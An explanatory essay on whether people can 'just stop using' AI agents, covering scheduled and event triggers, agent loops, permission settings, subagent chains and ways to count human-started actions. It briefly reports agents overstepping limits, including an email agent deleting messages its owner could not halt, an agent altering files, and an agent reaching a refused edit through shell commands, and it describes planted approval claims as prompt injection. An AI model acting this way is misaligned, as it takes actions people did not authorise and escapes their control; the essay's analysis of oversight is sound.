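# AI agents that act without a human request each time, and whether people could just stop using them

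## The claim that people can just stop using AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or placing an order, and ordinary software carries them out. Some agents act only after a person types an instruction. Others start at a set time, when something happens in another program, or when another agent calls them. This difference matters for a familiar argument about AI safety, which is roughly that AI does nothing until somebody asks it to, so people can stop asking if it goes wrong.

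The argument assumes that AI systems do not act without a request, and that people are able to stop making requests and would do so in time. Both assumptions were close to true of the chat assistants that most people used first. Whether they hold for an agent depends on how someone has set it up.

### Models, tools, agents and triggers

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that continues or answers it. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts a very large body of writing well. Between inputs, the model is a stored file and computes nothing. A chat assistant gives people a window where they can type to a model. A request, or prompt, is a message in which a person asks the system to do something at that moment.

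Suppose a shop owner pastes forty unread emails into a chat assistant and asks which ones need an answer today. The model returns a list. She disagrees about two of the emails and archives the rest by hand. She made every change to the inbox herself, because the model only produced text.

Suppose the shop owner gives the model tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a tool as a function in other software that an AI system can call, and a tool call as a response that sets a tool running. The model still only writes text, but some of that text now names a tool and its inputs in a fixed format, such as "archive" and a message number. Software around the model reads this text, archives the message and passes the result back to the model, which then writes the next call. *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the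 Claude models, describes this repeating cycle. The shop owner types "sort my inbox", and a minute later the messages are in their folders.

Her assistant now counts as an agent under the definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which is an AI system with tools that let it take actions. But there is no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and another Anthropic definition, under which the model directs its own process and use of tools. The first definition is the most practical because an observer can check whether a system has tools, whereas independence is a matter of degree. None of the three specifies how the work begins, so a buyer can't tell from the word "agent" whether a product waits for requests.

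After a week of typing the same sentence, the owner schedules the agent to sort her inbox at seven every morning. A run is one stretch of agent work, and a trigger is whatever starts a run. The schedule changes the trigger from her typed sentence to the clock. The model, the tools and the inbox stay the same, and the sorting may look identical, but the agent will now sort the inbox even on a day when she is ill and asks for nothing.

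Cloudflare, a company that hosts AI agents, describes a long-running agent in its developer documentation as one that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". The documentation illustrates the economics with a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 agents, each active 1% of the time, so that about 100 are running at any moment. The other 9,900 keep their data and wait for a trigger. From outside, an idle agent is hard to tell from a chat assistant that nobody is using, but the chat assistant stays idle until a person comes back to it.

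Some agents have more freedom than a fixed schedule allows. In November 2026, Anthropic published a guide to building "always-on agents", which it describes as running indefinitely and deciding how and when to act.

### Who stops, and what they stop

The claim that people can just stop using AI means different things depending on whether "people" refers to one person, an organisation or a whole society.

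An individual can stop by closing the app, which takes little effort, needs nobody's consent and takes effect at once. This is enough for the shop owner with a chat window, but it may do nothing for the one with a seven o'clock schedule, because a schedule stored on a company's servers does not depend on her app being open. She has to find the schedule and delete it. Even an agent that a person did start can be hard to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, could not halt her email agent from her phone while it was deleting messages and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

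An organisation stops using an AI agent by withdrawing it for everyone. Suppose all 200 office staff at a retailer use the email agent. If one employee gives it up, it keeps running for the other 199, as do any schedules that staff set up and forgot. To withdraw it, management has to know where it is in use and which accounts it can reach, and somebody has to take over sorting the email. This is ordinary administrative work that firms do with other software, but it takes authority and records that no single user has.

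Suppliers can withdraw a product too. In October 2026, after news of unintended actions by Anthropic's agents, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) that companies should take such agents off sale until they can fix them, as with a car that has defective brakes. A recall would be a stronger safeguard than relying on users to stop, because it would not depend on each user's decision, but somebody other than the user would have to carry it out.

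A society stops using a technology only when nearly everyone gives it up, including the firms that profit from it and those that expect their rivals to carry on. A firm that gives up its agents while its rivals keep theirs bears all of the losses and gets little of the benefit. Governments have renounced some technologies, such as biological weapons, through treaties and laws rather than by waiting for users to lose interest.

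Much of the argument's appeal comes from individual experience, since everyone has closed an app. But people often use it to conclude that AI as a whole cannot get out of control, because society could always stop using it. That conclusion needs separate support, because one person's ability to stop without losing anything is weak evidence that a firm can do the same, and hardly any evidence that a country can.

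### Why the claim suited chat assistants

The argument was reasonable when chat assistants were the main form of AI that the public used. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the model ran only after someone typed a message, and its answer changed nothing outside the chat window unless someone read it and acted on it. Users could ignore bad answers. If the answers stayed bad, they could stop using ChatGPT, which would also end the activity their requests caused.

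The philosopher Nick Bostrom provided terms for such differences in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts in the world on its own, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. An essay in Quillette (2024) classed ChatGPT at its launch as an oracle. It classed as genies the customised versions that OpenAI released a year later, which users could link to actions in other software.

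"Stop asking" works well against an oracle. It works only partly against a genie, which will start no new task without a command but will continue its current one. It doesn't work against a sovereign, and the reading group's notes point out that an AI doing an ordinary office job on its own would count as one. *Superintelligence 15* also records Bostrom's view that the line between genies and sovereigns is fine. For example, the email agent acts as a genie when it sorts the inbox on command, but if it is told once to sort the inbox every morning until further notice, it will keep doing so without another request.

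According to the same notes, people turn to agents that act without a request each time because a machine that waits for instructions needs a person there to give them. This can be slow and can limit how many machines anyone can run. The shop owner set her schedule for the same reason on a small scale, because she was tired of typing.

Even with an oracle, the protection was never complete. People act on bad advice, and closing the app afterwards does not undo what they did. They also check a system's answers less as they come to trust it. But an oracle could do damage only if somebody decided to act on its answer, which was a real safeguard.

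### The older debate about "tool AI"

Researchers argued over a similar safeguard a decade before ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI far beyond human ability. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

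Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. A tool shows the user that action, its probable results and other options that would score well, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that whenever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can choose to display the answer without acting on it. In his view, a very powerful AI in "tool mode" would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than the same AI as an agent. He also expected this to be the normal form of advanced AI, because practically all existing software could run that way. That claim was too broad, since a car's stability control would be useless if it had to show the driver a recommendation before applying the brakes.

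Karnofsky wanted a person between the recommendation and the act. "Stop asking" relies on a slightly different safeguard, a person making each request. The chat assistant had both. The shop owner removed the first when she let the agent archive messages itself, and the second when she set the schedule.

He considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun competitors. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In this answer, he hardly considered the possibility that agents would arrive as ordinary commercial products that customers wanted.

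The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen first published in 2016 and has since revised. It holds that tools tend to become agents for two reasons. One is economic. People want to be at their destination, Gwern writes, not to get good advice about the route, and a person who has to approve each step slows everything down. If the human takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, no improvement to the machine's part can make the whole process more than 1/*h* times faster. Gwern's example is a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half of the delay, so it can never run more than twice as fast. Suppose the email agent needs one minute to propose a sorting and its owner needs nine to approve it. Making the proposal instant would save her a tenth of the time, while dropping the approval would save nine tenths.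 As the machine gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the time, so the temptation to remove the person grows.

Gwern's other reason is that agents should also be more intelligent. A system that can choose what data to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to try next will learn more than one that passively receives a fixed set of examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. An agent can also always act as a tool by taking no action except to answer, so Gwern argues that it should never do worse than a tool. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but claims that the pressure toward them would remain.

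Karnofsky himself moved some way in this direction. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says he once thought the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for why experts seemed unworried about advanced AI, but no longer believed they had such a reason. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds a technical reason. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, it may be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He concluded that the tool approach was more likely to prove infeasible than he had thought, not that it had no potential.

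Events have supported Gwern's economic argument. Anthropic says it moved toward agents because customers' tasks no longer fit into a single exchange and customers wanted Claude to complete whole tasks. People who regard AI development as a grave danger give the same explanation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies make their AIs act as agents because it makes business sense and users want it.

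Karnofsky was nonetheless right that choosing an action and executing it are separate steps, and this still matters for control. In an agent built around a language model, the model writes out a tool call and other software performs it. This makes tool mode possible, because a developer can require a person to approve each call before it runs. The developer can just as easily remove that requirement if users find the approvals tedious.

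### Two questions about any deployment

A product's label is little help in judging whether "people can stop asking" applies to a particular AI system. To judge that, a reader needs to know who starts the work and what happens when nobody asks. Engineers who build agents use similar criteria to classify them. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* reports that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, classifies repeating agent work partly by what triggers it and what stops it.

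Applied to the shop owner's inbox, with one further arrangement added, the questions give these answers:

| Arrangement | Who or what starts the work | A week in which the owner asks for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant, emails pasted in | The owner, by typing | No output |
| Agent that sorts on request | The owner, by typing | No new runs, though one already under way continues |
| Agent that sorts at seven each morning | The clock, on a schedule she set once | Seven runs |
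| Agent that sorts each email as it arrives | Whoever writes to the shop, under a rule she set once | As many runs as there are emails |

The middle column is open to dispute. One could say that the owner starts the morning runs too, since the schedule was her idea, and how much AI activity "begins with a person" depends on whether those runs are counted that way. The right-hand column is the same either way, because a scheduled run still happens in a week when she types nothing, and she has to do something to prevent it.

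## Deciding who started an AI action

The human-started share measures how much AI activity begins with a person:

human-started share = human-started units ÷ all units

A percentage for who started AI actions means little unless whoever reports it says what unit they counted, how far back they looked for a person, and whether someone who sets a schedule counts as starting each scheduled run. Different choices can give anything from under 1% to 100% on the same logs.

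### Choosing a unit

Counting runs shows how often agents start work, but runs vary enormously in size because checking one email and rewriting a program each count as one. Counting tool calls gives more weight to runs in which an agent does more, but opening a file counts the same as sending money. Counting tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, measures computation. An agent that reads a long contract and then does nothing uses many tokens but hardly any tool calls.

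A turn is the stretch of agent work from one human message until the agent stops or someone interrupts it. Every turn starts with a person by definition, so figures about turns leave out scheduled runs and can't be used to measure how often agents act without a human request.

Researchers also use the same words for different things. For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected records of 635,886 executions of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They call each execution a session and group sessions into tasks. They note that other studies use "session" for a whole conversation, which is closer to their "task", and "turn" or "prompt" for what they call a session. A reader who compares "sessions" across two papers may be comparing executions with conversations.

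The same logs can give two very different but correct figures for the share of actions that humans started, depending on whether an agent's steps are credited to the prompt that led to them. *Codified Context* (2026) covers 70 days of work on one software project with an AI coding tool. The logs hold 283 conversations, with 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 "autonomous agent turns", meaning steps that agents took between prompts. Human prompts make up 14% of all these interactions. But each prompt led to about six agent turns, and if those turns also count as started by a human, the share is close to 100%.

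### How far back to look

Suppose an owner schedules an AI agent to run at seven. At seven, a run starts, and the model calls a tool that archives an email. Anyone counting human-started actions must decide how far back to trace the causes. Under a direct rule, an action is human-started only if a request comes immediately before it. Under a request rule, the chain of causes only has to lead back to a request, even through other agents. A setup rule also accepts a chain that leads back to anything a person once set up, including a schedule.

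Engineers have a standard way to record such chains. *PROV-DM*, published by the web standards body W3C, is a model for recording which people and activities produced a piece of data. Its definition of a start, quoted in Open Provenance's software documentation, distinguishes the trigger that set off an activity from the "starter", the activity that generated the trigger. For the morning run, the trigger is a signal from the clock and the starter is the scheduling program that sent it. The shop owner is neither, so to find her, somebody would have to follow the records back to the day she made the schedule.

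Long chains of agent actions also make it less clear what a person requested. *AgentPanel* (2026) describes an online forum in which agents discuss scientific questions. A new post or a timer can start an agent, and its posts can start others. Suppose a visitor asks one question, six agents reply, and their replies set off thirty more. Under the request rule, all 36 posts count as requested by the visitor, who may have expected one answer. The platform gives each agent a quota of interactions, which limits how long this can go on but doesn't change how the posts are attributed.

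Logs can mislead even about the immediate cause of an agent's action. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a scheduling program sent agents a fixed sentence telling them to check their "heartbeat" and take part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A heartbeat is a trigger that wakes an agent at a fixed interval to check for anything to do. This produced about 400 sessions per agent in a week. Each session began with a written prompt, so someone who counted prompts as requests would have wrongly concluded that a person had typed them all.

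*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents built with the OpenClaw software, found that most actions that seemed autonomous involved a person in some way. Somebody noticed a failure, restarted a job or triggered a heartbeat by hand, for instance by messaging the agent to "check email". GitHub's records are better than most because they list the trigger for 99.9% of sessions. However, 10.8% of sessions fall into a category that mixes chat messages with calls from other software, so the label alone isn't enough to tell whether a person or a program started them.

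Even perfect records would not settle whether a scheduled agent's later runs count as acts of the person who set the schedule. The philosopher Fred Dretske's chapter *Triggering and Structuring Causes* (2010) distinguishes a triggering cause, which sets a process off, from a structuring cause, which arranged things so that the trigger would have that effect. For a scheduled morning run, the clock is the triggering cause and the owner's decision is the structuring cause. Which one people single out depends on why they are asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes explaining an event from attributing responsibility for it. If the agent archives an urgent order, a customer asking who is responsible will reasonably look to the owner, while someone asking whether the agent will run tomorrow if nobody types anything needs to know about the clock.

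The claim that "people can just stop asking" is about what happens when nobody types anything. The request rule is the best one for testing it because it counts the work that would never have begun without a request. Subagents are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. The rule should count their work under the request that led to it, and it should exclude scheduled runs.

### One day of work under different rules

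Take a team whose agents did the following in one day:

| What started the work | Runs | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 typed requests, 40 calls each | 10 | 400 |
| One of those runs, which started 5 subagents making 30 calls each | 5 | 150 |
| An hourly schedule, 15 calls per run | 24 | 360 |
| Events such as an arriving email, 10 calls per run | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 59 | 1,110 |

The numbers are invented, but 40 calls per request is ordinary. Richards and colleagues found an average of 45.6 per session on GitHub. The three rules give these human-started shares:

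| Rule | Share of runs | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: a request comes immediately before | 10 of 59, or 17% | 10 of 1,110, or 0.9% |
| Request: the chain leads back to a request | 15 of 59, or 25% | 550 of 1,110, or 50% |
| Setup: the chain leads back to something a person set up | 59 of 59, or 100% | 1,110 of 1,110, or 100% |

The 0.9% comes from counting only the first call in each of the ten requested runs. The other 39 calls in each run follow the result of an earlier call, with no human message in between. The figure mostly reflects how long the runs are, so a headline saying that people have almost nothing to do with what AI does would be misleading. If each request led to 400 calls, the figure would fall further, even though the team had made the same requests.

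Under the request rule, requests account for 25% of the runs but 50% of the calls, because the requested runs are longer than the others. The remainder is more useful to anyone relying on people to stop making requests. If the team had typed nothing that day, its agents would still have run 44 times and made 560 calls.

The share also depends on the period measured. If the team types requests only from Monday to Friday while the schedule and the events continue through the weekend, the share under the request rule drops to 20% of runs and 41% of calls for the whole week, and to zero on Saturday.

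The share of calls that come from people's requests can fall even when people ask for just as much. If the team changes its hourly schedule to a half-hourly one, that share falls from 50% to 37% for the day, while the number of requests stays at ten. Anyone reporting a trend should therefore give the two totals as well as the percentage.

### What remains when every trigger is gone

A count of triggers shows how runs began. It doesn't show whether an agent would do anything if nothing started it. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, proposed a test for this in July 2026. Samuel Presgraves, an independent researcher, scores AI systems on seven dimensions of self-directed behaviour, such as setting goals, contacting people and keeping memories between sessions. The levels run from 0 to 5:

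| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing without direct input |
| 1 | Reacts to explicit triggers |
| 2 | Follows preset rules or schedules |
| 3 | Adapts to its surroundings within limits |
| 4 | Starts activity from its own internal state |
| 5 | Sets and revises its own goals |

Each system gets two scores on every dimension. The "Active" score covers periods when a user has given it a task or is talking to it, and the "Ambient" score covers the rest of the time. Presgraves separates them because an earlier version of the scale mixed the two, and an agent can act very independently during a task and then do nothing afterwards.

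Schedules can still fire and events can still arrive in an idle period. Presgraves uses what he calls the Idle-Gap Test to separate the resulting activity from self-direction. The test is to remove every prompt, schedule and outside event and see whether the system still produces anything from its internal state. If it doesn't, its idle score can't exceed 3. Idle work started by a schedule scores 2, and idle work started by an event scores 3 if the system adapts its response to the situation.

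These are the average scores for the six systems:

| System | Engaged (Active) | Idle (Ambient) |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes, a task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus, a task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code, a task agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Claude Code scores 4 for acting on its environment during a task and 0 when idle. Presgraves attributes all the idle activity of the three task agents to schedules that users had configured, and this activity would stop if those schedules were removed. Claude Code and Manus had scheduled runs, and Hermes had a nightly self-improvement cycle.

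Only Airi passed the test, and that result is weak because Presgraves developed Airi and was the only rater. Airi also runs partly on a timer. Presgraves defends this by treating a clock as a rule if it makes a system post a quotation every hour, but as a "substrate" if it only gives the system time to compute and leaves the content to its internal state. He acknowledges that a rater who rejects this distinction would cap the affected idle scores at 2. There is some reason to reject it, because a language model runs only when another program calls it. If that program counts as a trigger, it is hard to see how any agent of this kind could pass.

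The finding about task agents is more reliable because it depends only on a record of what the products did. But Presgraves worked mainly from documentation as it stood in May 2026, six months before Anthropic published its guide to always-on agents, so newer products may score differently. Averaging the scores also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which nobody has established.

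A low idle score does not show that agents would stop running if people stopped making requests, because the test also removes schedules and events. The team's agents could fail the test completely and still run 44 times on a day when nobody asked for anything.

### Commanded, triggered and proactive behaviour

Two agents that start at the same scheduled time may differ in how much the schedule determines for them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) draws this distinction in a theory of how agents should decide when to act. João Dias Ferreira, of the company Wyrde AI, offers definitions but reports no experiments, so the theory can be used to sort cases but provides no evidence of how common they are.

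Behaviour is commanded when it serves an instruction that comes from someone with authority over the agent, tells the agent to do something, and calls for action now. A phishing email that demands an urgent payment is not a command, because its sender has no authority over the agent. A schedule does not call for action now, because it is a standing rule, which "authorizes but does not command".

Behaviour is triggered when a fixed mechanism determines in advance whether, when and how the system responds. Ferreira's example is a thermostat, which switches on at a set temperature without deliberating. Behaviour is proactive when the agent's own assessment of the situation calls for it and no current instruction does. In the formal version, a standing commitment has a level of readiness λ, the situation sets a threshold ϑ, and the agent takes up the commitment only if λ > ϑ. The threshold generally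 rises when acting would be risky or would interrupt somebody, and falls when the matter is urgent. An agent that passes the threshold and then decides to wait has still behaved proactively, because it considered whether to act.

A clock can lead to either triggered or proactive behaviour. If the hourly schedule makes the team's software send the same reminder every time, the behaviour is triggered. If the schedule only wakes the agent to consider whether anything needs doing, anything the agent then decides to do is proactive. Ferreira's distinction is similar to the one Presgraves draws between a rule and a substrate, but Ferreira doesn't need to claim that the agent would carry on without its clock.

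Agents built on language models often fall somewhere between these cases. An agent given a seven o'clock instruction to sort the inbox has been told what to do, but it decides which emails matter. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, found the same split when they inspected twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants. Code creates an occasion to act, such as a timer, and the model decides what to do. In a companion called pulse, the model chooses at each heartbeat whether to explore, create something, contact the user or rest. In another, dylan-heartbeat, the model has to write an explicit no-action marker to stay silent. Otherwise, the software sends what the model wrote to the user's phone.

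A commanded action is also not always started by a human. A subagent acts on command when it follows orders from the agent above it, even if no person has spoken to it. A requested run can also include work that nobody requested. Ferreira describes an agent that is told to "send the report" and does so, which is commanded, but then points out a scheduling conflict, which is proactive. So the 550 calls that trace back to the team's requests may include some that no one on the team had in mind.

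### Has human initiation only moved to the setup?

One can object that people still start as much of this activity as they ever did, but they now decide once, when they write the schedule or the event rule, instead of each time. A tenant who sets up a standing order with a bank still pays the rent every month, and it would be odd to say that the bank's computer decided to pay it.

For questions of responsibility, this is largely right. The person who sets up an agent authorises what it does within the limits they gave it, and being asleep when it acts at seven in the morning does little to excuse them. The setup rule follows the same idea and counts 100% of the actions in the team's example as started by a human. But it would also count 100% for an agent that somebody installed five years ago and everyone has forgotten. Because the figure can hardly fall, it can't be used to show that human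 initiation has held steady.

Counting the decisions is more informative. Over 30 days, the team types 300 requests, each of which starts one run. In the same period, a single decision to set up an hourly schedule starts 720 runs. Deciding at setup rather than before each run changes how recent and specific the decision is when the agent acts, and whether anyone is present.

An agent usually starts work on a request within seconds, but it may follow a schedule that was set a month or even years earlier. An old instruction does no harm while circumstances stay the same, which is why standing orders suit rent. Its age matters when something has changed and nobody has reviewed the rule. Suppose a shop owner tells her agent in January to archive all mail from unfamiliar senders, which makes sense at the time. If she changes supplier in March, the agent may archive the new supplier's invoices.

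A standing instruction can be more specific than a typed request. "Archive everything from this address" is more exact than "deal with my inbox". But a standing trigger also lets a person leave the task open. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began with no task instruction. The agent chose its own work from built-in routines, under a policy that allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance but prohibited payments, publishing and destructive changes.

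One of the ten companion users Feng and colleagues interviewed had programmed her agent to wake on a schedule. On one of those runs, without being asked, it searched the website of a school she had once mentioned regretting not attending. "Waking him up was programmed," she told them, but what he did next was "something he decided at that moment". Her words are evidence of how the search felt to her, but they can't establish that the agent decides anything in the way a person does. They do accurately reflect that she had specified the time and the tools. The objection is right that she started the run, but it is a stretch to say that she initiated the search.

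Open-ended setups do not necessarily lead to much action. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports tests in which ten models received vague instructions and the records of public-service teams. The models mostly explored the files and seldom produced anything a team could use, and some of what they did produce contradicted the records.

The last change is that nobody needs to be present when a standing trigger starts the agent. Someone who types a request is usually at the screen when the agent begins and can notice a mistake, although people also start long tasks and walk away. The *GenericAgent* session started because the software detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, lists six, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, that can start in response to events such as a new email and often carry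 out the task without any human involvement.

An agent can be set up to ask for the person's confirmation at the steps that matter most. Another companion user lets her agent act freely when it orders takeaway food, but it must ask her to confirm at the end. Without such a step, control depends on limits that someone thought to set beforehand. A third user set such a limit only after she discovered that her agent had modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. She restricted it to reading files, which prevented a repeat.

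## How one request becomes many actions

A person often contributes only the initial request. The agent then chooses its later actions based on the results of earlier ones, and it may hand parts of the work to other agents that do the same.

### The tool loop on a small repair

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers, follows an agent through a small coding task. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains part of a program, and the tests check whether that part behaves correctly.

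The software around the model sends it this request, some standing instructions and descriptions of the tools it can call. The rest takes four rounds:

| Round | What the model writes | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to run the tests | Runs them and returns three failures |
| 2 | Two calls, to read auth.ts and its test file | Returns the contents of both files |
| 3 | A call to edit auth.ts and a call to run the tests again | Changes the file, runs the tests and returns three passes |
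| 4 | A message that the bug is fixed, with no tool call | Ends the loop and shows the developer the message |

One request has led to five tool calls. The developer supplied a goal and a file name, and the model chose the steps as it went. It could not have planned the edit at the start because it did not yet have the information about why the tests failed.

The model itself keeps no memory between rounds. As Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's coding agent adds each tool's output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. By the fourth round of the repair, the developer's six words are a tiny part of a prompt that is mostly program code and test output.

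Bolin writes that an agent can make hundreds of calls in one turn, so this text can outgrow the context window, the most a model can take in at once. The software then replaces the older parts with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the conversation. If the developer began with "leave the payment code alone", the agent could lose that rule and continue the task without it. Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a separate file, which the software sends every time.

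The loop normally ends when the model writes a response that contains no tool call, so the model determines when to stop. GitHub describes the software that runs the loop in Copilot, its coding agent, as "purely mechanical". An error, a person's interruption or a preset limit can also end the loop.

Anthropic's developer kit can limit the number of rounds in a run or the money it spends, but by default it limits neither. Setting the round limit, called "max turns", to two would have stopped the repair after the agent had read the files but before it changed anything. Limits matter most for requests with no obvious end. The repair is done when the tests in auth.ts pass, but an agent asked to "improve this codebase" can always find something else to improve.

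### Where a person can step in

The software can wait for a person's approval before it carries out a call, and the repair has five such points. Developers who use Anthropic's kit choose among six settings:

| Setting | What happens when the model asks for a tool |
|---|---|
| Default | Calls that no rule covers go to the application for approval, and the software refuses them if the application has no way to approve |
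| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands run without approval |
| Plan | The agent can explore and propose changes, but no edit runs without approval |
| Auto | A model decides whether to approve calls that would otherwise need a person |
| Don't ask | Calls that a rule approved in advance run, and the software refuses all others |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs, apart from a few tools that always require a person |

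These settings determine what happens when nobody is paying attention. If the developer has to approve each edit and goes to lunch, the agent stops at the first edit. With automatic approval, it continues until it finishes or reaches a limit. Requiring approval therefore lets a person halt an agent by doing nothing, which is close to what people mean when they say we can just stop asking. Once approval is automatic, stopping the agent early requires somebody to notice a problem and interrupt the run.

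Refusing a tool call limits an agent less than interrupting it does. The model receives the refusal as if it were the tool's result, and Anthropic notes that it typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. Suppose the developer refuses the edit to auth.ts but has already approved all shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The agent could then make the same edit with a shell command, without any malice, because its task is still to make the tests pass.

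Developers can still have automatically approved calls checked by adding a hook, a small program that inspects each call before it runs and can block it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the example of a script that searches database commands for words such as "DELETE" and "UPDATE" and rejects any that contain them. A hook works at any hour, but it only catches what its author thought of. The model that judges calls in the "auto" setting can respond to cases nobody listed, though it can also misjudge them. Neither gives the developer a chance to see a proposed edit and realise that the request itself was a mistake.

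### Agents that start other agents

An agent starts a subagent through a tool call. Suppose the developer asks for a security review of a program's login, database and payment code. The main agent can write three sets of instructions and start three subagents, which work at the same time. Each subagent runs its own tool loop and sends back a report, and the main agent combines the reports into an answer.

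In Claude Code, the main agent can start a subagent without the developer suggesting it. Even when the developer picks a particular subagent, the main agent writes the task message. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally receives its own standing instructions, the project's rules and the task message, but not the main agent's conversation with the developer. If the developer mentioned earlier that the payment system's "test" account holds real money, the subagent will get this information only if the main agent passes it on. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

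Information also gets lost on the way back. Only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent, which may summarise it again for the developer. A subagent could read fifty files and run twenty commands, and the developer might see two sentences about it.

Approval also becomes harder to follow. By default, Claude Code's subagents work in the background while the developer does something else. When a subagent needs permission to run a command, the request appears in the main session with the subagent's name. The developer then has to judge the command without having written the subagent's instructions or, probably, read its conversation. According to Anthropic, an approval that lasts for the rest of the session also covers the main conversation.

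In Claude Code, no message from an agent counts as a person's approval. This matters because a subagent may read a web page where someone has planted the sentence "the user has approved the deletion", and then repeat it in its report. The software delivers the report under a header stating that approval claims in it carry no authority from the user. The main agent might still believe the claim and attempt the deletion, but the attempt would go through the session's usual permission checks. Those checks would not help much in a session that approves everything.

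Some systems also pass permissions down the chain. In OpenClaw, a subagent copies the permissions of whoever sent the original request. It can keep that copy even if the owner later changes what the sender may do, although the system's general restrictions still apply.

### How the calls multiply

Subagents can start subagents of their own, so the number of calls can grow much faster than the number of requests. Suppose every agent makes *n* tool calls and starts *k* others, down to *d* layers below the main agent. The number of agents is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*d*. Multiplying by *n* and simplifying the sum gives the total number of calls, provided that *k* is greater than 1:

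total calls = *n*(*k*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*k* − 1)

With 30 calls per agent, four subagents each and two layers, one request yields 630 calls:

| Layer | Agents | Tool calls | Who wrote the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 1 | 30 | The person |
| First layer | 4 | 120 | The main agent |
| Second layer | 16 | 480 | A first-layer subagent |
| Total | 21 | 630 | |

About three quarters of the calls come from agents in the second layer, whose instructions are two steps removed from anything the person wrote. All 630 calls still count as human-started under the request rule. Approving every call, at ten seconds each, would take the person an hour and three quarters.

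An extra layer of subagents adds more calls than extra work per agent does. Doubling the calls per agent doubles the total to 1,260, while doubling the number of subagents each agent starts raises it to 2,190 and adding a third layer raises it to 2,550.

Claude Code allows up to three layers of subagents by default. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default maximum of five, with up to five active subagents per agent. Under OpenClaw's limits, if each agent that could start subagents started exactly five, and every agent made 30 calls, a single request would produce 3,906 agents and 117,180 calls.

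That last figure is what the settings permit, not a forecast. Real chains are uneven, most tasks don't divide so neatly, and somebody has to pay for the computation. Claude Code also limits how many subagents can run at once, to 20 by default. A full three-layer chain would need 84 in all, so some attempts to start a subagent would fail unless others had already finished. However, Anthropic sets no limit on how many a session can start in total.

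A spending limit controls the total more directly. In Anthropic's kit, the limit covers the subagents' costs as well as the main agent's, so it works whatever shape the chain takes. Once the limit is reached, the main agent can't start more subagents, and the software stops those still running in the background. But the developer has to set the limit before the run begins.

### Calls that cross company boundaries

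An agent can also call systems that belong to other companies. Two shared protocols, or standard message formats, make this easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents give tasks to one another. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of use, but this growth suggests that many developers are connecting agents to outside services.

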